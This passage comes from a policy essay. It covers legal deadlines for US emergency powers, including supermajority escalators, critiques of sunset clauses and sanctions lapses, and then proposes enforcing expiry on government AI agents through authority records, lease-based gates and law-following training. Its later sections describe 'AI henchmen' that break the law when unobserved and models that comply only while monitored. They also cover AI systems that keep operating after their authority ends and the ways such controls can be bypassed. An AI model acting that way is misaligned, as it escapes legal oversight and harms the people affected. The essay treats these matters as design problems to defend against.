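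Some constitutions require the largest majority at the start of an emergency. Hungary's required a two-thirds vote of parliament before an emergency could take effect. Germany's requires two-thirds of the Bundestag, its main legislative chamber, to declare a "state of defense", which then continues until both chambers vote to end it. A high initial threshold makes emergencies rarer, but it does nothing to end one that has begun. Ackerman wants approval to be easy at first, while people are frightened, and hard later. His survey compares constitutional texts, not the length of actual emergencies, so it cannot show which design works better.

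Scholars have proposed similar rules for leaders who seek re-election. In 2011 Tom Ginsburg, James Melton and Zachary Elkins suggested that an incumbent should need 55 percent of the vote for a second term, 60 percent for a third and so on. Shapira (2023), in *Preventing leaders' autocratic entrenchment by exponential super-majority threshold escalators*, prefers a steeper climb that reaches 95 percent for a fifth term, reasoning that a leader's power grows faster the longer he stays. No one has adopted his version. The nearest precedent he cites is a fixed threshold that Israel's Labor Party used in 1977, which required members of parliament who had served at least two terms to win 60 percent of the votes in the party's council. He credits this rule with keeping veterans from staying on. Under Ackerman's schedule, an emergency with steady support above 80 percent could last forever, while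 a threshold of 95 percent would be close to an absolute limit.

### Minority hostage-taking

A minority that can end an emergency can also trade its votes for concessions on other issues. The 31 senators in the imagined case might care little about detention but a lot about a tax bill. Their bargaining position improves as the threshold rises, because the president can lose 40 senators at the second vote but only 20 at the fourth.

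Some of this bargaining would be useful. Gilbert's *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* shows that supermajority rules make legal changes smaller as well as less likely. Suppose three legislators can raise a 1 percent tax and would prefer rates of 2, 10 and 20 percent. They can raise it to 10 percent by majority vote, but only to 2 percent if they must be unanimous. Under an escalator, the emergency ends if a renewal vote fails, so as the threshold rises, a president who wants to renew would have to trim the powers to what the most reluctant senator he needs will accept. This supports Ackerman's claim that the escalator would make emergencies milder. Ackerman proposes a single vote on the whole package, but the president could still trim the package before that vote.

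The danger from unrelated demands depends on what happens when authority lapses. In Ackerman's plan, the government loses an unusual power of detention but keeps the ordinary criminal law. If a sanctions emergency lapsed, frozen money could leave the country within hours, and a new emergency might not recover it. The same 21 senators could therefore demand much more. They would also have far more opportunities to do so, because each chamber would hold 282 votes a year if Congress had to vote every two months on each of the 47 emergencies clearly in force in June 2026.

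Ackerman regards the minority's veto as the purpose of the design, and he relies on voters to restrain its use. He writes that legislators can hold out only if a significant part of the public supports them, and that without such support no institution will protect civil liberties in the long run. By the same reasoning, senators who let an emergency lapse over an unrelated demand would risk being blamed for any attack that followed. That risk would deter them strongly after a terrorist attack but only weakly in a sanctions emergency that few voters had heard of.

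The constitutional lawyers Tribe and Gudridge criticized the plan in 2004, suggesting that requiring a supermajority might polarize a legislature as the dominant opinion overwhelmed doubters. They cited research by Cass Sunstein. Ackerman replied that this research concerned juries, whose members are novices shut in a room together, while experienced politicians hear competing arguments every day. He added that if supermajority rules had this effect, they would also make veto overrides and constitutional amendments more likely.

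Party division is a more serious problem for the plan today. The national energy emergency survived a Senate vote in 2025, for instance, but Republicans held only 53 seats, so it would have needed at least seven Democrats to pass a 60 percent vote. Any emergency that split the parties would probably end at the second vote, just over two months after it began, and the 70 and 80 percent steps would matter only for emergencies with support from both parties.

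### A governing party with 80 percent of the seats

Rising thresholds offer no protection if one party can reach the highest one alone. No American party is close to that now. The Democrats came near it after the 1936 election, when they held 77 percent of House seats (334 of 435) and 79 percent of Senate seats (76 of 96).

South Africa's threshold was low enough that one party could meet it alone. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the Assembly's 400 seats, when 240 votes were enough to renew an emergency indefinitely. A 70 percent step would have required 280 votes, so the party would have needed 14 from outside. Ackerman cites this as a reason for having more than two steps. In 2024 the party won 159 seats, too few to pass even the first extension on its own.

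Ackerman's voting rule cannot stop a party that holds 80 percent of the legislature from renewing an emergency. Under his proposal, the opposition would still control the oversight committees, judges would still hear individual cases, and the government could not impose censorship during an emergency. However, a party of that size could usually rewrite these protections too. An escalator therefore works best where political competition is already healthy and is weakest against a dominant party.

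### Whether a statute can bind later Congresses

South Africa's threshold is in its constitution, so an ordinary majority cannot remove it. Ackerman thought a constitutional amendment was a "nonstarter" in the United States. He instead proposed a framework statute, an ordinary law that sets the procedure for later decisions, as the National Emergencies Act does. That raises doubts about whether Congress may require a supermajority by statute and whether a later majority would have to respect that requirement.

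The two-month expiry is legally simple, since Congress often writes end dates into laws. Requiring more than a simple majority for renewal is harder. The Constitution has no express rule that Congress passes laws by simple majority, but its framers assumed one. The original text lists seven decisions that need a larger majority, such as ratifying a treaty or overriding a veto, and later amendments added two. If that list is complete, Congress cannot add to it by statute.

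Ackerman is generally skeptical of such additions. In the mid-1990s he campaigned against a House rule that required 60 percent for tax increases, and he served as counsel in a lawsuit against it, which the court dismissed because the representatives who sued lacked standing. He argues that emergency detention is different because it involves suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention. The Constitution permits that only in cases of "Rebellion or Invasion", whereas Congress is meant to use its power to tax all the time. A rising threshold is a reasonable way for Congress to keep the detention power exceptional.

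This argument does not extend far beyond detention. Most American emergencies are sanctions programs, which depend largely on Congress's power over foreign commerce. Congress uses that power constantly, so it resembles taxation more than the suspension of habeas corpus. A 60 percent rule for renewing sanctions would therefore be hard to defend on Ackerman's reasoning.

Even if the courts upheld an escalator, a later Congress could repeal it. Ackerman gives the example of a Senate that votes 75 to 25 to renew an emergency and fails because it needs 80. The 75 then try to repeal the framework statute, which takes only a simple majority. They could also leave it in place and pass a separate law continuing the one emergency. The president would presumably sign either, since he wants the emergency to continue. Opponents in the Senate could filibuster, but 60 senators can end debate. So 218 representatives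 and 60 senators could get around the 70 and 80 percent thresholds. A Senate majority could also lower the 60-vote requirement by changing the chamber's rules.

Congress could instead write the thresholds into each chamber's rules. Thresholds set this way might be easier to defend in court, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own procedure. They would also be easier to remove, since a majority in either chamber can change that chamber's rules on its own, as the House did in 2025.

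A stronger lock would require a supermajority to repeal the supermajority rule. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have argued that Congress may do this. Ackerman admits that it would solve his problem but rejects it because he does not find their reading of the Constitution plausible. Without such a lock, his statute is not entrenched in Gilbert's sense of being harder to change than ordinary law.

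Foreign courts have dealt with a related question about their own voting rules. Rivera León (2023), in *Judicial review of supermajority rules governing courts' own decision-making*, compares rules that require a supermajority of judges to strike down a law and finds statutory versions much weaker than constitutional ones. Peru lowered its requirement from six of seven judges to five without amending its constitution, and courts in Poland and Georgia struck down theirs. Courts accepted such rules more readily when they arrived together with a new court or new powers. The analogy is imperfect because these judges were ruling on limits to their own authority, but it favors pairing the escalator with a new, limited detention power, as Ackerman proposes, over adding it to powers presidents already have.

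Ackerman concedes that a later Congress can repeal his statute and relies on politics to protect it. Members who would vote to extend an emergency by two months might hesitate to repeal a law that an earlier Congress passed in calmer times as a guard against panic. Each failed attempt would make repeal harder. If repeal succeeded, the Supreme Court would have clear warning that Congress had abandoned its own restraints, and it could examine later detentions more skeptically.

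The record of the National Emergencies Act gives only limited reason to doubt this. Congress ignored the Act's six-month reviews for decades, but doing so required no vote and had no consequences for members. Repealing an escalator would take a public vote in both chambers, probably during a national debate on that very question. Still, Ackerman lists repeal "at a moment of panic" among the dangers of his plan, along with the risk that Congress will pass supplementary laws to get around it. *Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule, 2006) argues more broadly that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his remedy. Repeal is a clear example, since the fear that makes the escalator necessary may also lead Congress to abolish it.

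## The case against fixed deadlines

Supporters of fixed deadlines assume that Congress can judge within weeks whether an emergency should continue, and that rights are safer when an emergency has a legal end date. Scholars who favor a strong presidency reject the first assumption and would rely on voters to punish abuse. Several civil-liberties lawyers reject the second because they fear that a time limit makes exceptional powers easier to accept. They want courts to hold the government to ordinary law from the first day. A missed vote could also end foreign sanctions by accident.

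### Legislatures that come too late

Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, compare the American responses to the attacks of September 11 and the financial crisis of 2008. They borrow the idea that legislatures "come too late" to a crisis from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party. They argue that before a crisis, no group of legislators gains enough from preparation to push a bill onto a crowded agenda. Once the crisis begins, a legislature with hundreds of members, two chambers and a committee system cannot keep up with events.

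Presidents therefore act first, under whatever old law is at hand. Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a 1917 statute on trading with the enemy. In 2008 officials rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 statute that allowed loans but not company purchases, so they structured what was in effect a purchase as a loan. Congress then passes a new law that gives the president most of what he asked for.

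The 2008 crisis also showed how damaging a required vote can be. The Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, the House rejected the plan on 29 September, and stock markets plunged. Congress passed a modified version within days. Under an approval rule, a president would run a similar risk at each renewal, when the powers would already be in use.

This argument works better against a rule that requires permission in advance than against a deadline. Every plan for short deadlines lets the president act alone at first, and Congress has some chance to learn about the situation before it votes. The argument counts against a 30-day deadline only if the president still knows far more than Congress on day 30 and cannot share it. That may be true of a hunt for a terrorist cell, but it is hard to believe of the trade deficit, since the government publishes the figures every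 month.

Posner and Vermeule's account of bargaining even gives some support to deadlines. They argue that the more impatient side makes the concessions. In 2001, for example, the administration badly wanted the USA PATRIOT Act, so a revolt by House Republicans who cared about civil liberties won a sunset clause. A deadline would make every president impatient on a known date, so by this reasoning it should give Congress some leverage even when Congress knows less than the president.

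### Elections in place of deadlines

Their second argument is that limits written in advance soon stop working. After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed several laws to restrain presidents, including the National Emergencies Act. Then public anger cooled, the coalition behind the laws broke up, and later Congresses had little interest in enforcing them.

The Act is a poor example, however. A footnote in the 2009 article describes it as limiting new emergencies to two years, which it has never done. The president can postpone the Act's only expiry date without anyone else's approval. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is better evidence, and it shows that someone still has to make officials stop even when their authority expires automatically. It requires a president to withdraw troops from hostilities after 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress approves. *The Priority of Morality* (Cole,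 2004) reports that Congress had acted to enforce this limit only once.

Posner and Vermeule argue that politics, rather than law, restrains presidents. After September 11 the Bush administration claimed inherent constitutional power and defied several statutes. During the 2008 financial crisis it made no such claims and deferred to Congress. They attribute the change mainly to the administration's loss of popularity and credibility after setbacks in Iraq, the Abu Ghraib prison scandal and Hurricane Katrina. Bank rescues also divided the public more sharply over who would gain and who would pay. They had already argued for deference to the executive on security in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), and they developed the case for political over legal restraints in *The Executive Unbound*. Two crises are little evidence for a theory, especially when they differ as much as a terrorist attack and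 a financial panic.

The 2019 border emergency fits the theory fairly well. Congress failed twice to end it, and it ended only after an election brought in a new president. But that took 23 months, and the government kept building the wall in the meantime.

Elections work as a check only if voters know that an emergency exists and care about it. Voters knew about Covid-19, but few could name the emergencies over Nicaragua or Chinese securities. Posner and Vermeule could answer that an emergency voters don't mind does little harm, but many of the people whose property a sanctions order freezes are foreigners who cannot vote. A second-term president also cannot seek re-election, although he may still worry about his party.

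Posner adds in *Emergencies and political change* that emergencies have often freed governments from a stagnant status quo. If so, a deadline would sometimes end a useful reform adopted during the crisis. This loss would be serious only if Congress failed to keep the reform through ordinary legislation, as the argument about slow legislatures implies it would.

### A time limit as a license

*The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) compares Ackerman's plan for short emergencies with rising vote thresholds to a bargain with the devil. The public agrees to look away while the government does things the Constitution would normally forbid, in return for a promise that everything will go back to normal on schedule. The sunset clause makes the bargain attractive by reassuring people at the moment when, on past experience, they should be most suspicious.

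Critics also doubt that a deadline can end an emergency's effects, because these spread well beyond the powers that expire. A deadline on the declaration would not have affected either of the following cases. After September 11, a federal court upheld a Chicago-area law library's refusal to admit a man who had no photo identification showing his home address, citing the attacks as a reason. A California prosecutor trying a gang member for assault reminded the jury that some terrorists are "home-grown".

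Once a special legal status exists, politicians will also find it hard not to use it. Tribe and Gudridge imagine an attack on a shopping mall that kills a dozen people. It would be far smaller than September 11, but few politicians would want to tell the victims' families it was not an emergency. If attacks came every five years and each led to a six-month emergency, the country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rules. Each new attack would also look like proof that the previous powers were too weak, so Congress would probably make the next set broader.

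Critics of fixed deadlines also argue that terrorists can learn from a published timetable when the government's extra powers will lapse. An authority record would have the same drawback if it were public. This matters for surveillance or detention, if those powers prevent attacks, but hardly at all for tariffs.

Most of these objections are to Ackerman's plan in particular, which would create a new power of detention and then limit it. The ARTICLE ONE Act would create no new powers, only put a deadline on those that presidents already have. But it would have Congress vote on whether to approve the emergency response. A former Senate committee aide who testified in May 2024 counted this as an advantage because approval gives the response "political legitimacy", but critics who think the response is unlawful see that legitimacy as the danger.

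The danger is real if judges and the public look less closely at a measure once Congress has approved it. Judges generally do look less closely. Since Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case, American courts have treated presidential power as strongest when Congress has authorized its use. The ARTICLE ONE Act has a clause that tries to prevent approvals from having this effect, but no court has tested it.

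Ackerman acknowledged that his critics had found many problems in his plan. But he expected the alternative to be a president who met each attack with talk of war, and he preferred one who asked Congress for a limited emergency. His argument is stronger than his critics' if the realistic alternative is open-ended war powers, but if courts would otherwise hold the government to ordinary law, his plan would give up some of that constraint.

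### Harm that comes before the deadline

Cole, who has represented detainees in terrorism cases, thinks Ackerman's plan focuses on the wrong problem. He reviews three American campaigns of mass detention: the Palmer Raids that followed a series of 1919 bombings, the internment of 110,000 people of Japanese ancestry in the Second World War, and the detention of more than 5,000 foreign nationals after September 11. He writes that none of them caught the people it was supposed to catch. The raids lasted a couple of months, and most of those detained after September 11 were free within several months. The internment lasted longer but ended with the war. He thinks the main wrong was that the government locked people up without evidence against them, often because of their ancestry, religion or politics.

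A deadline would have done little about the internment camps. Congress repeatedly voted to fund them, so it would probably have approved renewals too. Under Ackerman's plan, many detainees would be released after 45 to 60 days, before the first vote that required more than a simple majority.

Emergency powers can do harm even when nobody declares an emergency, and a deadline that runs from the declaration would then never start. A 1950 law allowed the government to detain people it considered dangerous if an emergency arose. No president ever used it, and Congress repealed it in 1971. But the FBI cited it to justify spying on people it might one day detain. Its list of these people had 26,174 names in 1954 and later included Martin Luther King Jr.

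Officials can also avoid a time limit by using another law. Section 412 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the attorney general detain foreigners he suspected of terrorism, but he had to charge or release them within seven days. He never used the section in its first two years. He relied on older immigration and criminal laws instead, and the government held many people without charge for much longer than a week. Machine-enforced expiry would have the same weakness if officials could keep a system running by citing a different statute.

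Cole puts more trust in courts. He writes that, after he failed to interest Congress in their cases, eleven of his clients went free because judges refused to accept secret evidence against them. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 is a more recent success of this kind. A paper summarized on Notice & Comment defends the new case law and proposes that judges also presume that a broad emergency statute adds no new power where a more specific statute already covers the action. Such a rule limits what a president may do on the first day, but enforcing it can take much longer than any of the proposed deadlines. The government collected the tariffs for about a year before the Court ruled.

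The value of a deadline depends partly on when a power causes harm. Cole's argument is strong for detention, where much of the harm comes in the first weeks, but weaker for an asset freeze that presidents renew for 20 years, because the harm grows with each renewal.

He also disputes that emergencies are short. Osama bin Laden was still at large more than two years after September 11, and Britain kept emergency powers for 30 years during its conflict with the Irish Republican Army. People can underestimate a danger as well as panic about it, so the 21 percent who block a renewal under Ackerman's rule may be wrong. The success of this objection depends on how long the threat lasts and whether ordinary law can deal with it after the first few months.

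### Sanctions that nobody meant to end

The practical argument starts with sanctions, which most long-running US emergencies support. Cole gives the example of cutting off money to terrorist groups, which the government does partly under IEEPA. He thinks the rules are too broad, because they treat someone who sends coloring books to a day-care center like someone who sends a bomb. But he accepts that the effort has to continue for years and would fail if it lapsed after five to seven months.

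Under an approval rule that covered sanctions, an unrelated filibuster or a full calendar could end a program that nearly everyone supported. Banks would then have no legal basis to keep blocking the property. IEEPA lets a president keep property frozen after an emergency ends if he finds it necessary because of claims involving the foreign country or its nationals, but the rest of the program would still end. Senators took this problem seriously when they worked on earlier reform bills. The former committee aide recalled no member who disagreed with the principle of an approval rule, but said members debated its scope, including whether it should cover IEEPA.

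Accidental lapses do happen. The Export Administration Act expired in August 2001 because Congress had not agreed on a replacement, although hardly anyone wanted to stop controlling exports of sensitive technology. George W. Bush declared an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to keep the controls in force. Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018.

Supporters of deadlines reply that Congress should move the old sanctions programs into permanent law. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* suggests that if Congress has been content for the 1979 Iran emergency to last more than 40 years, it probably wants the president to have the powers that come with it whether or not there is an emergency. Congress could remove the word "emergency" from such programs and treat them as ordinary delegations, so that deadlines would apply only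 to real crises.

Opponents can answer that Congress is unlikely to write these programs into permanent law. By Posner and Vermeule's reasoning, no group of legislators gains much from rewriting programs that already work, and Congress took 17 years to do it for export controls. Permanent law would also remove the one regular check that remains, the president's yearly renewal. Healy (2024) warned a Senate committee that the government could easily turn IEEPA's powers against American citizens. Congress could address that concern by granting narrower powers in the new laws, but this would take more work and agreement. New sanctions would still begin as emergencies, so each would face at least one deadline before Congress could make it permanent.

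A longer deadline would reduce the risk of an accident. The Miller Center article proposes that a declaration last until 60 days into the next session of Congress. Since sessions normally begin in early January, an emergency declared in December would last about three months, and one declared in mid-January would last nearly fourteen months. Congress would have more time to legislate, but the president would also have more time to act alone than under any of the short-deadline bills.

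The sanctions argument holds only if Congress might fail to renew programs it supports, and the lapse of 2001 suggests that it might. Andrew Boyle proposes a single yearly vote on all sanctions programs, which would give Congress fewer votes to miss. But if Congress missed that one, dozens of programs would end on the same day.

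## The case for building the deadline into government AI systems

A law that ends emergency authority on a set date still depends on officials to stop using it, as the War Powers Resolution shows. Some legal scholars expect this problem to grow as governments give work to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. An official who thinks her authority has lapsed can refuse to continue, or work slowly while she asks a lawyer, but an AI agent built only to obey would carry on. However, designers can build software to stop at the deadline, which they cannot do with a civil servant.

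### Officials who can refuse

Presidents rely on people who have interests of their own. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a Lawfare research agenda by legal scholars, lists reasons a federal employee might resist an unlawful order. The law protects employees from punishment at work for refusing to break it. Those who comply risk prosecution under a later president, and many have moral or political commitments that a bad enough order would violate. An AI system has no such reasons to resist unless the law requires its designers to build in a substitute.

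Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives a recent example. After South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) extend the point to whole governments in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, but that a leader with an AI workforce loyal only to him could do without them. They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts. Much simpler technology could keep a lapsed power in use, since software that screens payments might just keep running the morning after the power expires.

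Human officials do not always resist abuses of emergency power. American officials carried out the wartime internment of people of Japanese ancestry, for example. Habit also keeps old programs going, and few clerks would notice that a routine power had lapsed overnight, let alone refuse to use it. When a power expires in the ordinary way, the speed of AI systems may matter more than their obedience. The Lawfare agenda warns that these systems could act before a court could stop them, leaving injured people to seek remedies afterwards, when remedies are harder to get. An automated agency could freeze or seize far more property in one day past the deadline than a human office would.

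### Systems that outlast the emergency

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) describes how AI systems deployed in an emergency might outlast it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, imagines a foreign adversary using AI to attack American infrastructure such as the power grid. Within hours, the president invokes IEEPA and other emergency powers, and AI systems begin to monitor network traffic, screen financial transactions and check that companies are complying. The crisis may pass in 48 hours, but nobody dismantles the systems, and those left from each emergency are available in the next.

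The scenario is hypothetical, and it leaves out what legal authority the systems would run on in the third month. If the president kept renewing the emergency, the authority would still exist, so machine-enforced expiry would not stop the systems. It would help only if the systems kept running after the authority had ended.

Rozenshtein also argues that emergencies used to be self-limiting, because wars ended and crises passed, but that constant AI-enabled attacks could remove this limit. His account fits the Civil War better than sanctions, where emergencies have lasted for decades without AI. He suggests that Congress could limit declarations to 30 or 60 days unless renewed. But he thinks presidents could veto such limits or interpret them narrowly, and he admits he is more confident in his diagnosis than in his remedies.

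He also asks whether bureaucratic friction might be "a feature, not a bug". Machine-enforced expiry would restore a small part of that friction by making the system stop at a known time. It would not replace the official who objects in the second week to a lawful but foolish order.

### Law-following AI

A broader proposal is to design government AI agents that refuse illegal instructions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and break the law whenever that helps and they are likely to get away with it.

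O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop the medicine that protects the prisoner's sight. The damage is permanent. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person and the state may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the government to test AI agents for lawfulness before using them in sensitive roles.

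An alternative is to keep AI agents entirely or almost entirely out of government. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this would last, because agents could make public services better and cheaper, the government may need them to oversee private AI systems, and rival countries might adopt them anyway.

A law-following agent should stop using an emergency power when it expires, without special instruction. Once a requisition power has lapsed, for example, taking a company's stock without its consent is unlawful, so the agent should refuse. But it would have to find out that the power had lapsed, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should decide what the law requires in doubtful cases. It could rely on its own reading, which might be eccentric. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court.

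More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge, England, in August 2025. According to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), few of them disputed that lawsuits would deter government AI agents less than they deter government employees. Some worried, however, that automatic compliance could give rules more force than legislators intended.

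The National Emergencies Act requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but Congress has long ignored this requirement. An AI agent that treated these reviews as a condition of the president's authority would shut down nearly every sanctions program. A fixed expiry date leaves much less to interpret, which is a good reason to enforce dates by machine before trying anything more ambitious.

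### Approval for each AI system

O'Keefe, who led the law-following proposal, concedes in a later article, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), that the proposal is not enough by itself, because the law always has gaps and clever AI systems will be good at finding them. He adds an approval rule for the AI systems themselves. Congress would name the government functions most open to abuse, perhaps including criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, and ban AI from them by default.

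To use a system for one of these functions, the president would have to send Congress a detailed proposal describing the model, its safeguards, test results and permitted users, and any changes the agency could make later. Congress would negotiate over the details and then pass an ordinary law allowing that one deployment. Agencies could develop and test systems without this approval.

For especially risky systems, O'Keefe suggests sunset clauses, which end an approval on a set date, and a rule that breaching any required safeguard voids the whole approval. Under that rule, if Congress required a log of every action and someone switched the log off in the second week, the agency would lose its permission to use the system that day, even if the approval had a year left to run.

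But only the legal permission would end, and the system would keep running until somebody turned it off. O'Keefe proposes civil and criminal penalties for officials who leave it on and vendors who willfully help them, similar to the penalties for spending money that Congress has not appropriated. His plan still depends on someone who can turn the system off and who fears prosecution enough to do so.

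The Lawfare agenda asks whether designers could make executive-branch AI comply automatically with court orders, but does not answer the question. None of these works contains a full design for automatic reversion, in which a system would stop when its authority ended and then undo what it had done.

### How machine-enforced expiry would work

These proposals and an older technique from computer networks could together form a design. The combination is an inference, and none of the works tests it.

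The system would need an authority record with a separate entry for each power, because an emergency can outlast a power claimed under it. The entry for an imaginary 30-day power to requisition medical supplies might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Power | Requisition medical supplies from private owners |
| Legal basis | One section of the emergency statute, and the declaration of 1 June |
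| Who may use it | The medical supply agency |
| Limits | Ventilators, masks and insulin only, with payment to the owner |
| In force from | Start of 1 June, Washington time |
| Expires | End of 30 June, Washington time |
| Renewal | None |

If Congress also had to approve the AI system, as O'Keefe proposes, that approval would need its own entry, and the agency could act only while both were in force.

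An AI agent acts through tools, such as a program that issues requisition orders or one that dispatches trucks. Each of the agent's permissions would depend on one legal power. A separate program between the agent and its tools, here called a gate, would check every request against the entry for the relevant power and reject anything outside its limits.

If a permission were tied to one legal basis, officials could still turn to another statute when a power lapsed, but they would need a new entry and new permissions, which would record the change.

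The gate would hold each permission on a short lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed this technique for networks in which workstations keep local copies of files from a central server. A workstation with a ten-second lease on a file can use its copy for ten seconds without contacting the server, but must then check with the server before using the file again. While the lease lasts, the server cannot change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out, so nobody has to reach the workstation to take its rights away.

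Leases would suit emergency powers for the same reason. A stop order can get lost, or an official can decline to send it, but a lease runs out if no message arrives. Let *T* be the expiry time in the authority record, *L* the normal length of a lease, and *ε* a small allowance for clocks that disagree. A lease issued at time *t* would end at

min(*t* + *L*, *T*) − *ε*

Including *T* ensures that no lease runs past the authority's scheduled end. The lease length *L* matters if the authority ends early, such as when the president terminates the emergency or a court rules against the government. The system could then continue for up to an hour after the decision entered the record if leases last one hour, or up to a day if they last one day.

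Very short leases also have a drawback. If the authority record went offline for ten minutes, an agency with five-minute leases would have to stop lawful work, but an agency that extended hour-long leases every half hour could continue.

Gray and Cheriton faced a similar trade-off. In the file system they studied, ten-second leases cut the messages needed to keep unshared files consistent by 90 percent compared with having workstations check every time, and longer leases saved few more. Their figures do not apply to government, where the right length depends on how much harm an agency could do before its lease ran out.

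Extending a lease would require a routine check that the record still showed the power in force. Renewing the authority itself would still take a legal decision. If the check failed for any reason, the gate would refuse further requests. Permission would end by default, as authority does under an approval rule.

Gray and Cheriton's lease method assumes computers that may crash or lose contact but otherwise follow the rules. An AI agent might not follow them, so the gate would have to enforce the lease.

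A system that stopped all activity at midnight could cause harm, for instance by leaving insulin in an unrefrigerated truck. The design therefore needs narrower permissions for winding down safely. The system could store goods properly, answer owners' questions and preserve records, but it could not take anything new. These permissions would need their own legal basis and end date. Otherwise an agency could describe almost any activity as winding down and continue it for months.

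While the power was in force, the gate would log every action, with its legal basis, the people it affected and whether it was complete. Forethought recommends that the government log its use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. When the power expired, the system would use the log to list actions for officials to consider reversing. It should not reverse them all automatically, because a savings clause may keep them valid and some would be harmful or impossible to undo.

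Unlike paper notices, a central record would also create the risk that one wrong entry could stop every agency that relied on it, or keep them all running. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a similar concern about law-following AI, that a single district judge's ruling could change the behavior of every AI agent at once. They suggest giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

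### Limits inside and outside the model

The gate sits outside the AI model. Developers can also train the model to stop when its legal authority ends, but a trained limit and an outside gate would fail in different ways.

A trained limit can account for what an action means. Suppose the requisition power has lapsed, and an official tells the agent to email a supplier demanding that it "donate" its masks by noon. Sending email needs no emergency permission, so the gate would let the message through. A well-trained model could recognize the demand as a requisition under another name and refuse to send it.

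But training is hard to verify. A system may follow the law only while it detects that someone is monitoring it, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025). Many tests measure how well AI systems perform legal tasks, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls for tests of whether they uphold legal rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that current methods may not work on faster and more capable systems.

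Even a model that reliably tried to obey the law could act on expired emergency powers if someone gave it a false date or a forged renewal notice. An agency could also replace it with a model that wasn't trained to obey the law.

Permissions enforced outside the model, by a gate that checks the authority record, do not depend on the model's judgment. A forged renewal notice might mislead the model, but the gate would still find no renewal in the record. Engineers could test the gate in advance by setting its clock forward. But the gate would control only the tools connected to it, so officials could do the same work by hand or on another system. Its administrators could also change its settings, and an attacker who broke into the authority record could shut down a lawful emergency response.

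O'Keefe and colleagues suggest two more outside checks. Government AI agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked an ID showing it had passed a law-following test. Congress could also require the government to run AI agents only on chips that would not support uncertified agents. Both measures would help keep out AI henchmen. Neither would detect that a certified agent's legal power had since expired, so they could supplement the gate but not replace it.

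### What developers tell models about authority

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use these documents to shape that behavior. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for them in January 2026.

Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, tell the model to judge the legitimacy of power by considering whether people are using or acquiring it by a fair process, whether meaningful checks apply to them and whether they are acting openly. They list ignoring judicial rulings as one way of circumventing constitutional limits on power. The model should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay from the *California Law Review*,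 treats this encouragement to refuse as the document's most striking feature. If the training worked, government AI agents would keep some of the human ability to refuse such requests.

These rules would help most in flagrant cases, such as an agency that kept requisitioning goods after a court had told it to stop. An agency that continued for two days because Congress was late with a vote might appear to pass the test, since it would be acting openly, under supervision and for a good purpose. The model would still need an authority record to establish that the power had ended.

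The constitution also tells the model not to resist if an appropriate person tries to stop or pause it. But it mainly protects Anthropic's own oversight. The main parties whose instructions count are Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users. A government agency would normally be an operator or a user. Congress is not one of these parties, although its laws can still affect the model through the constitution's rules on legitimacy and regulations that Anthropic must obey. If a power lapsed because Congress did nothing, the model might receive no instruction to stop.

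Another passage in the constitution advises the model to raise concerns before starting a task, because abandoning it midway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting. For example, a surgeon with doubts about an operation should decline it rather than stop partway through. A hard stop at midnight conflicts with this advice unless the agent plans for it. An agent that can look up the expiry date can decline work it would not finish in time, and wind-down permissions can cover any work still unfinished at the deadline.

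Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialized models do not fully fit it. A government buyer would therefore need to ask which rules apply to the model it is getting. Davidson and colleagues want developers to include rules against helping with coups, including a requirement to follow the law, both in documents like the constitution and in government contracts.

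### Days 29, 30 and 31

Suppose Congress has passed a 30-day approval rule, and on 1 June the president declares an emergency over an epidemic. An agency run largely by AI agents receives the power in the sample record. By 29 June it has issued 40 requisition orders. The goods from 30 orders have reached hospitals, the goods from six are in the agency's warehouses, and the goods from four are still with owners who have received their orders. Leases last an hour, with a one-minute allowance for clock errors.

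On day 29, a hospital asks for masks that would take three days to collect. The record shows no renewal, so the agent declines to issue an order that it could not complete before the power expires. It helps the hospital buy masks in the ordinary way and sends the human staff a draft list of all 40 orders. Declining is a cautious choice, because the power is still in force. The agency could instead have its agents issue orders until the last minute and let its lawyers decide about collection.

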